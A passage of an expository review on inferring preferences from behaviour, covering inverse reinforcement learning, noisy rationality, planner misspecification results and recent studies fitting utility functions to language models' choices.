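None of this quite establishes the conjecture. Ana's behaviour is complicated too, and a complicated planner with complicated rewards could still be the shortest way to generate it. Extra information doesn't always make a program longer. The laws of physics and the initial state of the universe may be the shortest description of its history, even though they also imply what would have happened under other conditions. Few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics just because physicists could write degenerate "laws" that list every event.

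The conjecture may well be true anyway. Physics probably works by simple laws, but the shortest program for a person's behaviour need not separate the rewards from everything else. The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Assuming that people usually move towards what they want would exclude it, but that assumption doesn't come from the data or from simplicity.

### Noisy rationality

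Most investigators make this assumption without discussing it, by using a planner called *noisily rational* or *Boltzmann-rational*. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × reward)

β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality. For two foods, the odds of soup over salad are exp(β × D), where D is the reward for soup minus the reward for salad.

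Suppose Ana takes soup 73% of the time. The odds are about 2.7, so β × D is about 1. This fits β = 1 with D = 1, but also β = 0.1 with D = 10, which is a strong preference acted on carelessly. The data determine only the product, as with the efficiency of the gas heater and the resistance of the walls. A negative β with a negative D fits too, and requiring β to be positive excludes this anti-rational Ana by definition.

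The unknown scale doesn't affect the ranking of Ana's foods, but it matters when comparing people. If Ben also takes soup 73% of the time and only one bowl is left, their choices don't show who would miss it more.

When a decision has several steps, the reward in the formula becomes the total reward the agent can expect after the action if it then acts optimally. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of its value, and a reward two steps away counts for 81%.

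### Donuts on the way to the vegetarian cafe

Noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Someone may smoke every day while wishing to quit, and a model that predicts this perfectly can still be wrong about what the person values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) introduced a class of planners that includes one such bias, *hyperbolic discounting*. An agent with this bias divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is a constant. With k = 1 and delays in days, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to it now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44, and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the $110 and then changes its mind on day 30.

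In Evans and colleagues' example, an agent walks through a small town to find a meal, and the shortest way to a vegetarian cafe goes past a donut shop. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a donut gives a utility of 10 on arrival and −4 one step later, while the cafe gives 2 on arrival and 10 one step later. The donut shop is three steps from the start, and the cafe is one step further.

| | Donut shop | Cafe |
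|---|---|---|
| Total reward without discounting | 6 | 12 |
| Discounted value at the start | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Discounted value at the donut shop's door | 8.0 | 4.3 |

A *naive* agent doesn't foresee the change, so it sets off for the cafe and ends up eating donuts. A *sophisticated* agent foresees it and takes a detour that avoids the donut shop. With a five-step detour, the cafe is still worth 1.8 at the start, slightly more than the donuts.

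Evans and colleagues then gave their program three walks by one agent, which ended at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. Using a model without time inconsistency, they inferred that the agent prefers donuts, and treated the visit to the cafe as noise. With hyperbolic discounting, the probability that the agent prefers the cafe was 0.59. Changing only the planners that the class allowed therefore reversed the conclusion, though 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds. The probability rises if the prior gives less weight to very noisy agents.

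The program also infers beliefs. If the agent takes the detour and a noodle shop on that side of town is closed, the agent may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed. The more firmly the agent believed the shop was open, the more strongly the detour suggests that it likes noodles. If the agent knew the shop was closed, the detour is no evidence that it likes noodles.

To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same walks. In one experiment, 120 people rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation. They had already seen the agent go to the cafe twice, which made that answer easier to reach. The agreement shows that the program draws inferences somewhat as people do, but not that either is right, because no real person with known preferences took the walks.

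### Which planner errors are harmless

No class of planners will include every human bias, so it matters how much harm it does to assume the wrong planner. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which departures from the usual planners still leave the inferred rewards accurate enough, assuming unlimited data. Their stricter standard requires the rewards to rank all possible policies in the right order, while the weaker one requires only that they identify the best policies correctly.

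| Assumed planner | Harmless errors, stricter standard | Harmless errors, weaker standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | None | None |
| Noisily rational | A wrong β | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often |
| Rational, with a bonus for random behaviour | A wrong size of bonus | No simple description |

So it doesn't matter that nobody can measure β, and an investigator who wants to know only Ana's favourite lunch can be wrong about much of her planner, provided that Ana chooses her favourite most often. The agent at the donut shop's door doesn't meet this condition, because its most frequent action there isn't its best one. An investigator who assumes noisy rationality will therefore mistake systematic temptation for a preference.

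A wrong discount factor matters under either standard. Skalse and Abate presumed in 2022 that a nearly correct factor would still give nearly correct rewards, but in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they proved that it need not. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are exactly opposite. An error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred rewards 0.5 or more from the true ones. So can a slightly wrong model of where the agent's actions lead.

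A made-up case shows how this happens. Ana picks option B, which gives her 1 at once, over option A, which gives her nothing. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the investigator assumes 0.91. One reward function that fits her choice under that assumption gives A a reward of 900 now and −989 at the next step. With the assumed factor, A is worth 900 − 0.91 × 989, or about 0, so B is better by about 1. With Ana's real factor, the same rewards make A worth 900 − 0.90 × 989, or about 10, so anyone who used them to choose for her would pick A.

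Rewards of 900 and −989 are implausible for a lunch, and a prior against large numbers would exclude them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. For instance, if only one step in the problem carries any reward, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. But such a restriction is another structural assumption, and it helps only if the true reward function satisfies it.

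Skalse and Abate also proved that, for any planner whose policy changes smoothly with the rewards, two almost identical policies can come from almost opposite reward functions. Suppose soup is worth 10.001 to Ana, salad is worth 10, and β is 1. She takes soup 50.025% of the time. If the two values were swapped, she would take it 49.975% of the time, a difference too small to detect in any realistic record of her choices. Confusing the two cases would lose her only 0.001 per choice. But a β of 0.0001 and a gap of 10 would also produce 50.025%, so we can't tell from her choices that the loss is small.

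These are worst cases. The theorems don't establish how often they occur, but they do show that a roughly correct planner is not guaranteed to give roughly correct preferences.

### Learning the biases, or assuming what counts as one

An investigator could try to learn the planner from data instead of listing biases by hand. In 2019, Shah and others studied whether this was feasible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an anonymous draft from about the same time in which a very flexible planner starts at noisy rationality and is then adapted to a systematically irrational agent. They call it a promising first try. This kind of learning also requires assuming either that the true planner is close to noisy rationality, or that the investigator knows the agent's rewards in some tasks and can learn the planner there.

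The theorem does not apply when the investigator knows the rewards in some tasks, because behaviour is then not the only evidence. For example, researchers could pay Ana to find her way through mazes and see how far ahead she plans. To apply the result to her lunches, they would have to assume that she plans as well for lunch as she does in the mazes, and that she cared only about the money in the mazes.

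Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any solution needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One such assumption is that paying more for chocolate because it tastes better expresses a preference, while paying more because of one's social security number is a bias. People must already share many such assumptions, since they routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree.

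However, psychologists who studied the Allais paradox, a well-known puzzle about gambles, found that people disagreed about the rational answer and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So an investigator who writes down normative assumptions has to decide whose to use. Seeing inside the agent wouldn't remove this choice, because nothing in the mechanism is labelled as a belief or a preference.

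The choice matters in practice for an AI system that serves people's inferred preferences. Suppose the system shows someone manipulative advertisements and the person buys the product. The person may be a rational buyer who now wants the product, or their wants may be unchanged and the advertisements may have disrupted their planner. Both explanations fit every purchase, but only the second gives the system a reason to stop showing the advertisements.

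### Bounds instead of one answer

An investigator can also keep every explanation that fits and report only what those explanations have in common. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) did this for the beliefs of AI agents in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*. They ask what an agent will do in a new environment. They assume that the agent chooses whatever it expects to give the most utility, and that the investigator can observe that utility. They also assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed, which they call *grounding*.

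In one example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure affects recovery. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of them naturally have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 cures both of these types, and treatment 0 cures one. Now every patient also takes a second drug that makes blood pressure good. Which treatment will the system believe is better?

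For the three other types, nobody has seen what either treatment does when blood pressure is good. The system could believe anything from no cures to three:

| | Lowest possible belief | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with treatment 1 | 2 in 5 | 5 in 5 |
| Recovery with treatment 0 | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |

The system could believe that the advantage of treatment 1 is anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. The data therefore rule out some beliefs, but the system could still choose either treatment. If nine types in ten had naturally good blood pressure, and treatment 1 cured eight of those nine while treatment 0 cured three, the advantage would have to be between 0.4 and 0.6. The investigator could then be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0.

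Bounds like these are useful for safety if they exclude the dangerous decisions, even when several harmless ones remain. They tend to be narrow when the new conditions were common in the data and wide when those conditions were rare, so the bounds help least in unfamiliar situations. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't reveal whether an AI system regards its own decisions as fair or harmful.

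The bounds still rest on structural assumptions. Grounding is a strong one, since psychologists found that participants in the two-step task had odd ideas about the rules. Bellot and colleagues can relax it to approximate competence and allow for imperfect rationality or a slightly different goal, but this widens the bounds. Knowing which variables affect which would narrow them. This approach is less likely to give a confidently wrong answer than learning or assuming a planner, but its bounds are often too wide to be informative.

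### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers now fit preferences to the choices of language models too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The model had to answer A or B. Mazeika and colleagues also swapped the order of the options and combined the answers, then fitted a close relative of noisy rationality. Each outcome x has a utility that varies from one occasion to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and

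P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of triples. The larger models also valued gambles at close to the average utility of their outcomes. When asked free-text questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

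They fitted the utility of saving N lives in a country as a·ln(N) + b, then used the fits to calculate exchange rates, meaning how many lives in one country were worth one in another. For GPT-4o, about ten American lives equalled one Japanese life. These rates can exaggerate small differences in utility. If two countries share the same a, the rate is exp(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference in b. A Δb of 0.5 gives a rate of 2.7 when a is 0.5, but 12 when a is 0.2.

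A good fit shows that one ranking summarises the model's answers and predicts new ones, which would not be possible if the answers were random or contradictory. But it doesn't show that the model wants the outcomes at the top. Every utility function in the class is paired with the same assumed planner, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, reversing both the utilities and the planner would fit equally well. A less contrived alternative is that the model picks the answer a typical assistant in its training data would give. This could also produce a consistent ranking, without any tendency to bring about the top-ranked outcomes.

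*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows the role of the assumed planner especially clearly. A language model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with an exponential formula. The paper interprets the difference between two options' scores as a scaled difference in utility. The model's choices then automatically fit the exponential form of noisy rationality, whatever the reason for the scores, so the fit is not evidence of a preference. The paper separately tests whether the choices obey the axioms of utility theory.

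A better test is whether the fitted utilities predict a different kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven models and correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its text won a competition. The outcome was high in the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Other language models judged the texts without being told which version had produced them.

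| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse, that the judges could tell the difference, and that a promised outcome could affect the writing. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are no evidence that the preferences motivate a model in other contexts. That seems right for the quality of writing, though the models may not have believed in the sponsor. The sample also left out the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zhou and Ackerman cite another study in which preferences matched the models' donation advice and refusals but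 had mixed or no effects on task performance.

Critics have also questioned the coherence itself. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) turns a statement into a "ladder" of seven versions, the original plus three worse and three better, which differ in a single property that ought to matter. A coherent agent should prefer each version to the ones below it. The results from 100 ladders cast doubt on whether language models have coherent values. They also suggest that small models trained to imitate larger ones may be more coherent than the larger models, which fits poorly with the claim that coherence grows with size.

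*Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of questioning affects the gap between the preferences that models state and those that their choices reveal. A choice that commits a model to work, such as picking a task that it then has to carry out, is probably better evidence of its preferences than a ranking of imaginary events. But an investigator still needs a planner to interpret such a choice, since a model might pick a task because it likes the task, expects to do it well, or expects the user to want it done.
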